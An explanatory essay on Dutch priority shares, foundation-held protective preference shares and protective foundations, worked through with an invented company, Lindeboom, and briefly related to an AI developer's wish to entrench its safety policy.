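# Dutch priority shares and foundation-held preference shares as defences of a company's mission and independence

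## What priority shares, preference shares and foundations are

Dutch companies can place special shares with a foundation to make it harder for a buyer or a majority of shareholders to change who runs the company or its purpose. A foundation (*stichting*) is a legal person with a stated purpose and a board, but no members or owners. It may hold a priority share, which carries control rights set out in the company's constitution, such as a veto over amendments to that constitution. Or it may hold an option on protective preference shares, which carry full voting rights at a very low price. The company issues these shares only when the foundation asks for them. Listed Dutch companies have used these arrangements mostly to prevent unwanted takeovers. A foundation with similar rights could also block changes to an AI developer's safety policy, its published commitments on when it will test,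 restrict, delay or stop a model.

### The company, its boards and its interest

Most Dutch listed companies are NVs (*naamloze vennootschappen*), or public limited companies. Chambers' *Shareholders’ Rights & Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), a guide by Dutch practitioners, sets out the basic rules. An NV's constitution is its articles of association (the charter, in American terms), which anyone can read in the trade register. Shareholders make decisions in the general meeting by a simple majority of the votes cast, whatever the attendance, unless the law or the articles require more. The general meeting appoints the directors and can suspend or dismiss them. Shareholders with 3% of the capital can put an item on the agenda, and those with 10% can ask a court for permission to call a meeting if the company refuses.

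The meeting has much less say over policy, because board decisions generally do not need the shareholders' approval. The main exception for an NV is a decision that significantly changes the company's identity or character. An investor who dislikes the strategy therefore tries to replace the board, which it can do with a majority of the votes at a single meeting. Dutch defences mainly make it harder to replace the board this way.

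Most of these companies have two boards, according to the OECD's *The Netherlands case study*. A management board of executives runs the company and a supervisory board of non-executives oversees it, though the law also permits a single board. Some companies fall under a statutory scheme called the structure regime, in which the supervisory board appoints the managers rather than the general meeting. VEB, the association of Dutch retail investors, counted 14 companies under this regime among 66 listed companies in December 2014.

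Dutch directors must serve the company interest, which is wider than the shareholders' interest. Koster (2018), in *Na AkzoNobel meer bescherming vereist voor beursvennootschappen*, quotes the Supreme Court's April 2014 ruling that when a company runs an enterprise, its interest usually lies mainly in the lasting success of that enterprise. The interests of employees, creditors and other stakeholders also count in the board's decisions. Dutch writers call this the Rhineland model. It also underlies a 2021 statute that lets the board of a listed company suspend certain shareholder votes on directors for up to 250 days. Olaerts, Vos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tussentijdse evaluatie van de wettelijke bedenktijd voor het bestuur van beursvennootschappen* that this period is meant to give the board time to weigh stakeholders' interests before it settles on a policy.

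A board with this duty may refuse an offer that many shareholders would accept. The paint maker AkzoNobel turned down €73 a share in cash from Nippon Paint and Sherwin-Williams. ANP's *Beleggers zetten AkzoNobel fors hoger na afwijzing overnamebod* reported that the share rose 19.5% to €62.78 on the news, which puts the offer almost 40% above the earlier price. AkzoNobel said that the bid undervalued the company and its prospects, and that the company already had a merger under way with another firm. Investors complain that they cannot easily check such reasoning. ANP's *VEB wil opheldering Arcadis over afwijzen overnamevoorstellen* reported that VEB asked the board of the engineering firm Arcadis to explain how it had judged two proposals from the Canadian company WSP Global after it rejected both.

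If the board refuses, the bidder can still make its offer directly to the shareholders. This is called a hostile bid. The company's interest gives the directors a reason to resist it, but does not give them any votes.

### The foundation and its two kinds of share

A foundation can hold the votes or the veto. It is useful here because it has no owners, so a bidder cannot buy it as it could buy a friendly company that held a blocking stake, and no shareholders' meeting can replace its board. The foundation's own articles determine who chooses the board. When a foundation exists to defend one particular company, Dutch lawyers call it a protective foundation or continuity foundation.

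The English names of the two shares are easy to confuse, but "priority" refers to control and "preference" to money. Chambers defines priority shares as shares to which the articles attach special governance rights, typically the right to make binding nominations for director posts and the right to approve major decisions, such as amending the articles or dissolving the company. The general meeting must follow a binding nomination unless a prescribed majority sets it aside. One share is enough to confer these rights, because they come from the articles and don't depend on how many votes the share carries. Historically, many Dutch companies gave their priority shares to insiders, who used them to prevent ordinary shareholders from controlling board appointments.

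A preference share entitles its holder to a fixed dividend before the ordinary shareholders receive theirs. In a protective preference share, the vote matters more than the dividend. The share's price is low because Dutch law allocates votes by nominal value, an amount fixed in the articles that may be a tiny fraction of the market price, regardless of what an investor paid on the exchange. According to a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, each share has one vote if all shares have the same nominal value, and votes vary with nominal value if the amounts differ. An NV may also agree to leave up to 75% of the nominal value unpaid until it calls for the money. Existing shareholders normally have a right to buy their proportion of any new issue, but not when the company issues preference shares.

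Companies rarely leave these preference shares outstanding. They usually give the foundation a call option, which lets it have the shares issued to it when it chooses. According to the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, the company grants the option when there is no threat, the foundation exercises it when a hostile bid arises, and the company cancels or redeems the shares once the threat has passed.

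A depositary-receipt foundation (trust office), by contrast, permanently holds the company's ordinary shares and issues non-voting receipts for them to investors. It votes at every meeting for holders who have not asked for a proxy. The OECD reports that 7% of Dutch listed companies have such a foundation and that these foundations tend to vote with management or abstain.

### A standing veto and a dormant option

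Lindeboom NV, an invented company that makes equipment for treating drinking water, illustrates the difference between the two devices. It has 100 million ordinary shares, each with a nominal value of €0.10 and a market price of €40. One foundation holds a single priority share, and under the articles nobody can amend the company's purpose clause without that foundation's approval. A second foundation holds a call option on up to 100 million preference shares, each also with a nominal value of €0.10.

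A competitor buys 29 million shares for €1.16 billion. It stops there because at 30% of the votes Dutch law would require it to bid for all the shares. It then demands a general meeting to replace the supervisory board. Suppose holders of 70 million shares vote, close to the 71.5% average turnout that the OECD gives for mid-sized Dutch listed companies in 2024. The competitor then has 41% of the votes cast and needs a little over 6 million more votes to win.

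The second foundation now exercises its option in full. It pays a quarter of the nominal value, €2.5 million, and receives 100 million votes, half of all the votes in the company. Because many ordinary shareholders stay away from the meeting, the foundation has 59% of the 170 million votes cast and the competitor 17%, and the proposal fails. While it holds the shares, the foundation can also vote on every other agenda item, including those unrelated to the competitor. Once the competitor gives up or reaches an agreement with the board, Lindeboom cancels the preference shares, and the voting balance returns to what it was before.

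The priority foundation played no part in this defence because its only right concerns the purpose clause. It would have mattered a good deal if the articles had also given it a right of binding nomination. Its right over the purpose clause becomes important if the defence fails. Suppose the competitor later acquires 80 million shares and proposes to remove drinking water from the company's purpose. The general meeting votes in favour by a wide margin, but the foundation withholds its approval and the clause stays. The foundation needs no money to do this, does not have to show that anyone is threatening the company, and can refuse again next year or in twenty years.

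A priority share gives its holder a permanent veto, but only over the decisions listed in the articles. The foundation's option on preference shares gives it general voting power for a limited time once it exercises the option. Loyens & Loeff states that the courts do not accept indefinite use of the option, and it treats priority shares held by a foundation as different from the classic takeover defence. Investors who object to how a company or its foundation has acted can turn to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) lists annulling resolutions and dismissing directors among the measures the court can take after a finding of mismanagement.

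### What each device protects against

The foundation's option on preference shares is the stronger defence against a hostile bidder because it denies the bidder a voting majority when one would give it control. A priority share does not stop anyone from buying the company, but it can make the purchase less attractive, especially if it carries a right of binding nomination, because the buyer would then own the shares and still struggle to appoint the board.

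An activist shareholder is an investor who campaigns to change the company's strategy or its directors, often with a fairly small stake. Cornelisse, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*, name issuing protective shares to a foundation and binding nominations among the common Dutch defences against activists, and say that companies typically build them in before they list. Both defences work through votes, which activists seldom rely on. Olaerts and colleagues found that most activist campaigns at Dutch listed companies do not concern the appointment or dismissal of directors, and that the great majority make no use of formal shareholder rights. A foundation has no obvious way to counter an investor who persuades the board in private or embarrasses it in the press.

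A priority share works best against a change of purpose, because the foundation can veto the change whether a new owner, the existing shareholders or the company's own directors propose it. An option on preference shares could defeat the same amendment once, but the majority could propose it again after the company has withdrawn the shares. The protection a priority share gives depends on how well its drafter foresaw which decisions would matter. Lindeboom's new owner, for example, could leave the purpose clause untouched, appoint directors of its choice and let them run down the drinking-water business through ordinary management decisions that would not need the foundation's approval.

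It is harder to say whether either device deters attacks. Loyens & Loeff claims that simply having a protective foundation can discourage unsolicited bids. This is plausible, but the firm advises on such structures and so has an interest in the claim. Olaerts and colleagues looked for a deterrent effect of the 250-day period and found no evidence for or against one, because there were too few hostile bids and activist campaigns to support a conclusion. Successful hostile bids hardly occur in the Netherlands. The same shortage of cases would make it difficult to measure the foundations' deterrent effect.

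### How common they are

The most detailed count is VEB's from December 2014. It covers 66 companies in the three main Amsterdam share indices and leaves out several companies governed by foreign law.

| Index | Companies | Preference-share foundation | Priority-share foundation | Depositary-receipt foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEX (largest) | 22 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| AMX (mid-sized) | 22 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
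| AScX (small) | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 66 | 34 (52%) | 7 (11%) | 9 (14%) |

AkzoNobel and Arcadis were among the seven companies with a priority foundation. VEB said that these foundations were becoming less popular and that the property company Wereldhave had recently abolished its own.

Other counts of the preference-share device roughly agree, allowing for their different samples. DutchNews' *Dutch blue chip firms 'well protected' against hostile takeovers* (2013) cited a newspaper's finding that 17 of the 25 AEX companies could use a friendly foundation, a looser test than VEB's. Timmermans (2018), in *Ontwikkelingen rondom de stichting continuïteit*, reported that more than half of Dutch listed companies had granted such an option. Loyens & Loeff gives a figure "often cited at 35%+", without a source. This lower figure may reflect a decline, or it may come from counting the whole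 market, since VEB's numbers fall from 59% among the largest companies to 41% among the small ones.

More recent studies cover all types of defence. Olaerts and colleagues found in 2024 that only one Dutch listed company had none. VEB studied the subject again in November 2026, looking at the 75 largest Amsterdam companies. Drimble's short notice, *Zo weren beursbedrijven ongewenste kopers en kritische aandeelhouders* (2026), mentions strong defences but gives no numbers.

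Foundations rarely exercise their options. VEB knew of three cases in the decade before its 2014 count: the industrial group Stork, the chip-equipment maker ASM International, and the telecoms company KPN, whose foundation exercised its option against the Mexican group América Móvil in the summer of 2013.

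## Setting up the foundation that holds the shares

The company normally sets up the foundation that will protect it. Chazen and Werdmuller (2015), in *The Dutch Poison Pill*, describe how the company arranges the foundation and finds its first directors when it grants the call option. The company has the most influence at that point. After a foundation is set up, its founders have only the powers that its articles give them (van Veen 2024, *The Netherlands Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*).

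The founder goes to a civil-law notary, who draws up a deed in Dutch containing the foundation's articles. The articles must give the foundation a name that includes the word *stichting*, state its purpose, set out how directors are appointed and dismissed, name a Dutch municipality as its seat, and say where any remaining assets go if it closes. The deed usually also names the first directors. The notary must make sure the articles are adequate, but no state body approves the purpose or the directors, and the founder need not put in any capital. The directors must then enter the foundation in the trade register. Until they do, they are personally liable, alongside the foundation, for whatever they sign in its name.

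### The purpose clause

The foundation that protects the postal company PostNL has a typical continuity purpose. PostNL describes it as safeguarding the interests of the company, its business and everyone involved, in particular by keeping out influences that could threaten the company's "continuity, independence and identity". This purpose is broad and does not rank the three. A takeover by a foreign buyer that promised heavy investment might improve PostNL's continuity but end its independence, and the foundation's board could justify either opposing or allowing it. The breadth is useful because the drafter cannot know what form a threat will take. Foundations that hold priority shares often have an equally broad purpose. *The Dutch 'Stichting'* (2020), a white paper by the law firm Houthoff, describes the usual purpose as serving the best interests of the company and all its stakeholders.

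A mission clause protects something that the company could abandon and still prosper. For Lindeboom, the invented maker of drinking-water equipment, it might read "to ensure that equipment for safe drinking water remains the company's main business, even where another business would be more profitable". If Lindeboom's directors wanted to move into cooling systems for factories because margins are better there, a foundation with a continuity purpose could approve the change, and perhaps should, but one with the mission purpose would have to refuse. If a hostile bidder devoted to drinking water appeared, the continuity purpose could give the foundation a reason to resist, while the mission clause would not.

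The founder also has to decide what should happen if the mission threatens the company's survival, which the Lindeboom clause leaves open. An AI developer would face this problem early. Delaying a model for safety reasons can reduce revenue and drive away investors, so a foundation charged with protecting the developer's continuity would have a reason to favour release.

The purpose clause later determines what the board may lawfully do. Article 2:291 of the Civil Code, as amended by the *Wet bestuur en toezicht rechtspersonen* (Staatsblad, 2020), a statute on boards, requires foundation directors to be guided by the interest of the foundation and of any enterprise or organisation connected with it. A foundation has no owners whose wishes could define that interest, so the directors have to look mainly to its purpose. Directors who use a veto for another end, even an admirable one, breach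 their duty. According to van Veen, a court can dissolve a foundation that seriously violates its own articles if the public prosecutor or an interested party requests it.

Houthoff, which sells such structures, claims that a well-built one is safe from the courts as long as the foundation keeps to its documents. The Stork case of 2007 gives some support to that condition. Chazen and Werdmuller report that the Enterprise Chamber held that the preference shares could not remain in place because the option agreement covered hostile bidders and not activists. That wording was in the option agreement, not the purpose clause, but a founder should expect a court to read both closely.

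### Outsiders or the company's own directors

The law sets no minimum number of directors. The articles may give one director several votes, but never more than all the others have together. They must also provide for every director being absent or unable to act. Older foundations can wait until they next amend their articles to add this rule, but Loyens & Loeff warns that a court may fill an empty board in the meantime. A board with an even number of directors can deadlock. Heuten (2024), in *Rechterlijke benoeming van tijdelijk bestuurder in stichting met specifieke opdracht*, discusses a July 2023 case in which the district court in The Hague appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote to a foundation in dispute.

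Protective foundations usually recruit former chief executives and retired corporate lawyers as directors, according to Chazen and Werdmuller. The wealth manager Van Lanschot Kempen lists three outsiders as directors of its foundation: A.E. van der Pauw, the chair and a former partner of the law firm Allen & Overy; H.P.M. Kivits, a former chair of the board of the theatre producer Stage Entertainment; and J.H.H. Heller, a former chief executive of Louwman Group and of the bank and insurer Argenta. PostNL's foundation had four directors at the end of 2021, all independent of the company.

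AkzoNobel's foundation, which holds priority shares with rights over board nominations and amendments to the articles, has a board of insiders. According to AkzoNobel's *Stichting Akzo Nobel fact sheet* (2017), its four directors are the members of the company's supervisory board who do not sit on the audit committee. If that rule still held at the end of 2025, the four were among the seven supervisory directors named in AkzoNobel (2025): Ben Noteboom (the chair), Ester Baiget, Hans Van Bylen, Jaska de Bakker, Wouter Kolk, Hans-Joachim Müller and Ute Wolf. In April 2026 the shareholders added Robert Schuchna, a representative of the activist investor Cevian, to the supervisory board (AkzoNobel, 2026). Read literally, the 2017 rule would put him on the foundation's board too unless he joined the audit committee.

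The two kinds of share partly explain the difference. AkzoNobel's *Annual General Meeting of shareholders 2026* (2026) shows that the priority shares carried 38,400 votes in March 2026, against about 171 million on the common shares. A foundation that exercises an option on preference shares can end up with more than 30% of the votes, and it must be independent of the company to be exempt from the duty to bid for all the shares. Option-holding foundations therefore have a legal reason to be run by outsiders, whatever the company thinks of outside scrutiny.

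A foundation board made up of company insiders knows the company well and hears of trouble early. It also answers indirectly to shareholders, who elect the supervisory board. But its members judge the same question twice, first as company directors and then as foundation directors. Both of AkzoNobel's boards took part in rejecting the offer from Nippon Paint and Sherwin-Williams, as chemXplore's *AkzoNobel to file SEC F-4 for Axalta merger* reported. The bidders withdrew, but if shareholders had tried to replace the supervisory board, four of the directors whose seats were at stake could have decided whether the foundation would protect them.

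The statutory conflict-of-interest rule offers limited protection here. A foundation director with a conflicting personal interest may not take part in a decision, and if this leaves nobody able to decide, the matter goes to the foundation's supervisory board. If there is no supervisory board, the same directors may decide after all under the rule published in the Staatsblad, but they must record their reasons in writing. The articles can provide otherwise, and a founder who chooses insiders as directors should make sure they do.

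Insiders are a poor choice for guarding a mission, because they may have approved the change the foundation should examine. AkzoNobel's planned merger with the American coatings company Axalta comes close to this. Quartr's *Axalta Coating Systems (AXTA) Proxy filing summary*, a secondary source, says that the merged company will have a single class of shares and no anti-takeover foundation. AkzoNobel's shareholders approved the merger and new articles on 5 August 2026, according to European Coatings (2026). The foundation can veto such amendments, so the decision to give up its position presumably fell to four members of the supervisory board, which had unanimously recommended the merger. The deal was not yet complete in November 2026, when the British competition authority threatened an in-depth investigation, according to the CMA's *AkzoNobel / Axalta merger inquiry* (2026).

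Outsiders are at a disadvantage too, because they depend largely on the company's management to tell them what is going on. The articles, or an agreement with the company, can give them the right to see documents and to meet staff without a manager present.

### Choosing successors

In many foundations, the sitting directors appoint new ones, a method called co-optation. AkzoNobel's foundation uses it too, but the pool of candidates is so small that the directors have little real choice. At Van Lanschot Kempen's foundation, directors serve four-year terms and may be reappointed without limit.

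Co-optation prevents a bidder from controlling these appointments, even after it has bought the company. It also means the founder doesn't have to find an outside body that will be trustworthy in thirty years.

When a foundation's directors choose their own successors, nobody outside the foundation can correct a bad choice. The company picks the first directors, who are likely to pick people they know and agree with, so its original selection can shape the board for decades. For a takeover defence, this may be what the company wants. Chazen and Werdmuller point out that the company can rely on the option only if the foundation's board shares its concerns. The company's lasting influence is a greater risk for a mission foundation, which may have to refuse the company's management.

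The articles can moderate this by limiting reappointments or by letting outside parties appoint or dismiss some directors. Lindeboom's founder might let an association of water utilities appoint one of the three directors. A bidder could then lobby the association, but winning it over would gain the bidder only one vote.

### Changing the articles and closing the foundation

Under article 2:293 of the Civil Code, a foundation can amend its articles only if the articles allow it. They can allow changes to some provisions and not others, or require someone else's approval. If the articles don't provide for amendment, only the district court can amend them. It can do so under article 2:294 when leaving them unchanged would have results that nobody could reasonably have wanted at the founding, and it must change the text as little as possible.

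The board of a protective foundation can usually amend the articles and merge, convert or dissolve the foundation. This suits a foundation meant to protect a company's continuity, but it is dangerous for one meant to protect a mission, because three directors with a notary could rewrite the clause that binds them. A founder can fix the purpose clause and leave the procedural articles open to amendment, but a fixed clause may become outdated. If Lindeboom's clause named a particular filtration method, the foundation might end up defending obsolete equipment until a court agreed to change the wording.

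The board can also dissolve the foundation unless the articles provide otherwise, though van Veen says that as a rule it may do so only when there is no prospect of achieving the purpose. A court can dissolve a foundation that has no resources and is unlikely to get any. The founder should settle in advance what happens to a priority share if the foundation is dissolved. Otherwise the veto could pass to whoever receives the foundation's remaining assets, or lapse because nobody is left to exercise it.

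### Who pays

A protective foundation has hardly any income. If it ever takes the preference shares, it pays for them with a bank loan, but its directors want a fee and liability insurance every year, and they need their own lawyers and bankers when a bid arrives. The company commonly agrees to pay these bills under a cost agreement. Chazen and Werdmuller describe a different arrangement, in which the loan also covers legal and administrative costs and the foundation services the debt with the dividend on the preference shares. A foundation that holds only a priority share has no such dividend.

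If Lindeboom's mission foundation pays three directors €15,000 each and spends €10,000 on insurance and €20,000 on advice, it needs €75,000 in a quiet year and perhaps ten times as much in a year of litigation. The company can easily cover a quiet year, but litigation makes the foundation dependent on the company, because the foundation has to ask for the larger sum in the middle of a dispute.

In a takeover fight, the company has good reason to pay the foundation's costs because the two usually want the same result. When the foundation vetoes something the company's directors want, those directors can question invoices, object to the choice of law firm or pay late. Even honest foundation directors will hesitate to use the veto if the foundation cannot afford advice. A better cost agreement would oblige the company to pay on demand, give it no say over advisers and require it to keep enough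 money in the foundation's own account to cover one serious dispute.

### Who can call the directors to account

As Wareman and Celik (2022) observe in *Verruimde rechtsmiddelen tegen ongewenste stichtingbestuurder*, a foundation has no members or shareholders who could start a director's dismissal, and sometimes it has no supervisory board either. The founder can add one, which may suspend any director at any time unless the articles provide otherwise. Foundations without a sizeable business do not have to publish accounts or reports.

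Under article 2:298, a district court can remove a foundation director for neglecting the task, for other weighty reasons, for a drastic change of circumstances that makes it unreasonable for the director to stay, or for disobeying a court order to provide information. It can suspend the director while it investigates. A removed director may not serve on the board of any foundation for five years, unless the director bears no serious blame. The legislature widened these grounds in July 2021, but they still concern serious failings or changed circumstances, so a board that weighs a bid carefully and reaches a conclusion others think foolish has probably given no ground for removal. Rechtbank Zeeland-West-Brabant's *Ontslag en benoeming bestuurder* (2021) records a court dismissing a foundation director for clear mismanagement and appointing a successor.

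Only the public prosecutor or an interested party can bring such a case. Interested parties generally include the founder, the foundation's directors and others closely involved in the matter. An employee or customer who thought the foundation had betrayed its mission would first have to persuade the court that they qualified. The company, as founder, would qualify much more easily, so the party restrained by a mission veto may be the one best placed to sue the directors. The founder can correct this by giving other parties enforcement rights in the articles.

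Personal liability puts only a little pressure on directors. They are jointly liable to the foundation for performing their duties improperly, but only if their conduct deserves a "serious reproach", and the claim belongs to the foundation, whose board is unlikely to sue its own members. Directors can also be liable for the foundation's debts if manifestly improper management causes its bankruptcy. Van Veen writes that this applies only to foundations that pay corporate income tax, but the text in Staatsblad applies the basic liability to all foundations. It limits only some stricter rules, including the one that reverses the burden of proof, to foundations that pay the tax or must draw up full accounts.

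### How such a foundation goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that management captures the foundation, since the company chooses the first directors, supplies their information and pays their bills. A sign of capture is that the foundation takes its advice from the company's own lawyers and adopts management's view without asking for evidence. A long record of agreement is weaker evidence, because the two boards should agree most of the time if the foundation exists to defend against takeovers. If it exists to protect the mission, there is reason for suspicion when it has never objected.

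Inaction is harder to spot because these foundations seldom have anything to do. Elliott Advisors, the activist investor that campaigned at AkzoNobel in 2017, found that the foundation there had not used its nomination right in six years. Van Lanschot Kempen's foundation has never issued a press release. Neither fact shows whether the board is attentive. Missed meetings, expired board terms and a lapsed bank facility are better signs of neglect. If a foundation has had no registered directors for a year and nobody can reach it at its address, the Chamber of Commerce must dissolve it.

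A board can also drift from its purpose, for instance by using a mission veto to push for general improvements to the company. Signs of this are that the board's stated reasons for its decisions don't match the purpose clause, or that a later amendment brings the clause into line with them. Outsiders can find the amendment in the trade register, where the board has to file the new articles, but they will see the reasons only if the founder has obliged the board to publish them.

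## Writing the rights of a priority share

The statutory basis for the priority share is a single sentence in article 2:92 of the Civil Code (Staatsblad, 2000). It allows a company's articles of association to attach special rights of control to a class of shares, as long as the articles describe those rights. Drafters usually choose from the rights to nominate directors, to approve or propose amendments to the articles, and to approve share issues, mergers and dissolution.

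The articles cannot take some powers away from the general meeting. According to The Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Country Comparative Guide* (2024), only the general meeting can amend the articles or adopt the annual accounts. The articles can require the foundation's approval for an amendment, but under the law published in 2000 they cannot require it for adopting the accounts. An NV also cannot simply let its foundation appoint the directors. *De bijzondere positie van de bestuurder van de nv of bv*, a Dutch study of directors' legal position, explains that the strongest limit an NV can put on the meeting's power of appointment is a binding nomination.

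### Binding nominations

With a right of binding nomination, the foundation puts forward the candidates and the general meeting appoints from among them. Article 2:133, in the wording of Staatsblad (2011), allows the articles of association to provide that appointments follow a nomination. The foundation may name just one candidate for a seat. Shareholders then cannot vote for somebody else, and a vote on the nomination appoints the candidate unless the meeting first removes the nomination's binding force.

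This keeps a new majority shareholder from filling the boards with its own people, but it does not protect the existing directors from dismissal. The general meeting can dismiss a director by simple majority unless the articles require more, and under article 2:134 they can require at most two thirds of the votes cast, representing more than half the capital. A hostile majority at Lindeboom could therefore dismiss the whole supervisory board, but only the foundation's candidates could replace it. The two sides could repeat this for some time, which would harm the company more than either of them.

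The right also gives the foundation no say over what directors do once appointed. Under the structure regime, the supervisory board appoints the managers, so the right does not apply to them.

### How many votes it takes to set a nomination aside

Article 2:133 allows the general meeting to set aside a binding nomination by two thirds of the votes cast, if those votes represent more than half the issued capital. Lindeboom has 100 million ordinary shares, and its single priority share is too small to affect the calculation. Opponents of a nomination therefore need just over 50 million votes if 75 million or fewer are cast, and two thirds of the votes if more are cast.

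The Dutch Corporate Governance Code recommends a lower threshold. According to the law firm Buren, this is a majority of the votes cast, and the company may require that majority to represent a set proportion of the issued capital, of at most one third. Listed companies must follow the Code or explain why they do not. The last column below uses the highest threshold the Code accepts.

| Votes cast | Votes needed under article 2:133 | Votes needed under the Code |
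| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 million | Impossible | 33.3 million (83%) |
| 60 million | Just over 50 million (83%) | 33.3 million (56%) |
| 71.5 million | Just over 50 million (70%) | Just over 35.75 million (50%) |
| 75 million | Just over 50 million (67%) | Just over 37.5 million (50%) |
| 90 million | 60 million (67%) | Just over 45 million (50%) |
| 100 million | 66.7 million (67%) | Just over 50 million (50%) |

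At the average turnout of 71.5 million, the competitor with 29 million shares needs another 21 million votes under the statutory rule, about half of everyone else's. Under the Code's rule it needs fewer than 7 million, the same as in an ordinary vote. At a well-attended meeting, a nomination right that follows the Code therefore adds almost nothing to the board's protection. It matters only when attendance is low, and even then the Code allows the company to call a second meeting at which a simple majority is enough.

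If Lindeboom's other foundation exercises its option on 100 million preference shares, the issued capital doubles to 200 million shares. All the ordinary shareholders voting together could not then represent more than half of the capital, as the statutory rule for setting aside a nomination requires. While the preference shares exist, nobody can use that rule without the other foundation's help.

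### Approval of amendments

Article 2:121 empowers the general meeting to amend the articles but allows the articles to restrict that power. The articles can therefore require the foundation's prior approval for any amendment, or only for amendments to particular clauses. The statute does not provide for a supermajority vote to override a missing approval.

This makes approval of amendments a much firmer right than nomination, because a large enough majority can always outvote a nomination but normally cannot override a refusal to approve an amendment. The exception comes from article 2:8, which applies to everyone whom the law or the articles involve in the company's organisation. Under that article, as printed in the statute book *Rechtspersonen* (Bulten and Nowak, eds., 2026), a rule does not apply where its effect in the circumstances would be unacceptable by standards of reasonableness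 and fairness. The test is demanding, so a foundation runs little risk of being overridden if it refuses for reasons connected with its purpose. The risk is greater if it refuses in order to extract a payment.

An opponent might try to delete the approval requirement first and then change the purpose clause. Article 2:121 also blocks this, because a clause that restricts the amendment of other clauses can itself be amended only under the same restriction. The foundation would therefore have to approve the removal of its own veto. Lindeboom's articles would have this protection even if their approval requirement covered only the purpose clause.

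The drafter should still spell it out, and should extend the veto to every clause on which the priority share depends, including the easily overlooked clause on cancelling shares. Chambers notes that a company normally needs a shareholder's consent to cancel that shareholder's shares, but not if the articles provide for cancellation against repayment. If Lindeboom's articles contained such a provision for the priority share, the general meeting could cancel it by repaying the foundation ten cents.

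Some articles go further and let the general meeting vote on an amendment only if the foundation has proposed it. This right of sole initiative lets the foundation prevent a vote by doing nothing, and gives it control over the wording. With an approval right, shareholders can debate and pass a change, and the foundation has to refuse openly if it wants to block it. An approval right therefore better suits a founder who wants the foundation to explain itself. Sole initiative also makes an inattentive foundation more damaging, because nobody else can propose even a harmless correction.

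The articles can also prohibit any amendment of a clause. Shareholders can then change it only by a unanimous vote at a meeting where the entire issued capital is present or represented, which will practically never happen at a listed company. This would protect the clause better than any veto, but the foundation could not relax it either, even if the wording came to obstruct the mission.

### Share issues, mergers and dissolution

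The general meeting has the power to issue shares, but The Legal 500 includes this among the powers that the articles can give to another body of the company. The articles can also leave the power with the general meeting and require the foundation's approval. Either version prevents the company from creating a controlling stake for an investor whom the foundation distrusts, but neither stops an investor from buying existing shares on the exchange. Either may also delay a growing company that needs to raise money quickly, so the drafter might exempt small issues and any preference shares that the company has already promised to a protective foundation.

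A foundation with a general veto over amendments to the articles should also have a say when its company merges into another one. Under article 2:317, a resolution to merge needs the same approvals as an amendment, unless the articles make a different rule for mergers. The foundation could lose its say if a drafter writes a special merger clause and forgets to include the foundation. A separate article requires the consent of any class of shareholders whose rights the merger would harm. The general rule for ordinary shareholders is lighter, and CFA Institute's *Shareowner Rights across Markets* gives it as two thirds of the votes cast if less than half the capital is represented.

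Many deals that newspapers call mergers involve no merger of the company itself. Axalta's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, describes how AkzoNobel will combine with Axalta, whose legal seat is in Bermuda. A new Bermuda subsidiary of AkzoNobel will merge into Axalta, and Axalta's shareholders will receive 0.6539 new AkzoNobel shares for each of theirs. AkzoNobel will own Axalta without itself having merged, so a clause requiring approval "for a merger of the company" might not cover the deal. A veto over amendments to the articles would cover it only if the deal also required an amendment, for instance to raise the maximum capital. Approval of share issues is the more reliable safeguard, because any deal paid for in new shares requires a share issue.

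The general meeting can decide to dissolve an NV, but a right to approve that decision lets the foundation block it. The right cannot prevent the company from ending through bankruptcy or a court order, and it comes too late if the board has already sold the company's valuable assets.

For Lindeboom, a clause covering these decisions could read: "The general meeting may resolve to amend these articles, to issue shares, or to merge, divide, convert or dissolve the company only with the prior approval of the holder of the priority share."

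### Ways around the veto

Conversion is on that list because it replaces one set of articles with another. Under article 2:18, an NV that changes its legal form must meet the requirements for an amendment. It normally also needs nine tenths of the votes cast, unless it is becoming a private company (*besloten vennootschap*, or BV). A general veto over amendments therefore covers conversion, but whether a veto over one clause does is open to dispute. Lindeboom's shareholders could turn it into a BV, copy the purpose clause word for word, leave out the priority share, and argue that the protected clause had not changed. The foundation would have a good answer, because the new articles remove its right of approval, but naming conversion in the original articles avoids the lawsuit. The wording should also cover a move to a foreign legal form, because the foundation's rights may have no equivalent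 there.

Moving the business is a more serious problem. Suppose Lindeboom's board transfers the drinking-water factories, patents and staff to a new subsidiary. Lindeboom's purpose clause and the foundation's veto over it remain unchanged. But the subsidiary's own articles include no priority share, and Lindeboom's board casts the votes of its only shareholder, Lindeboom. The subsidiary can then switch to factory cooling or sell the patents. Lindeboom's general meeting must approve a decision that significantly changes the company's identity or character, but the bidder may control that meeting, and the foundation has no say unless Lindeboom's articles give it one.

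The remedy is to require the foundation's approval before the board transfers the core assets, sells or pledges shares in the subsidiary that owns them, or votes to amend that subsidiary's articles. One reason to grant this right through a share is that Article 2:129 of the Dutch Civil Code allows an NV's articles to subject board decisions only to the approval of a body of the company. The holders of a special class of shares, meeting together, count as such a body, but an outside foundation with no shares does not. The list of decisions should be precise, because a foundation that had to approve every sale of equipment would be acting as a second management board.

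A veto over amendments to the articles does not cover policies that sit outside them, which the board can change at any time. If Lindeboom published a promise to supply public water utilities before industrial customers during a drought, it could withdraw that promise without a shareholder vote or a notary. An AI developer's safety policy normally sits outside the articles too.

A company can give the foundation a veto over changes to a policy in two ways. It can copthe policy into the articles, where the veto applies, but every correction then needs a shareholder vote and a notarial deed. Or the articles can require the foundation's approval before the board changes the policy. This suits a text that needs frequent revision, provided the articles say which changes need approval and who decides borderline cases. If the rule covers only changes that weaken the policy, the board will be tempted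 to describe every change as a clarification. Neither method forces the board to comply with the policy. According to Chambers, the articles can also give certain classes of shareholders a right to instruct the board. This is a stronger tool, but a foundation with that right takes on part of the responsibility for running the company.

### What happens when approval is missing

If the general meeting amends the articles without the approval they require, the resolution is void under article 2:14. But a resolution with an ordinary procedural defect, such as a mistake in how the chair ran the vote, stands until a court annuls it, and the right to ask for annulment expires after a year. Article 2:15 excludes missing approvals from that category, so the foundation doesn't lose its veto after a year. The foundation can also approve the resolution afterwards, unless the meeting has set it a reasonable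 deadline that has passed.

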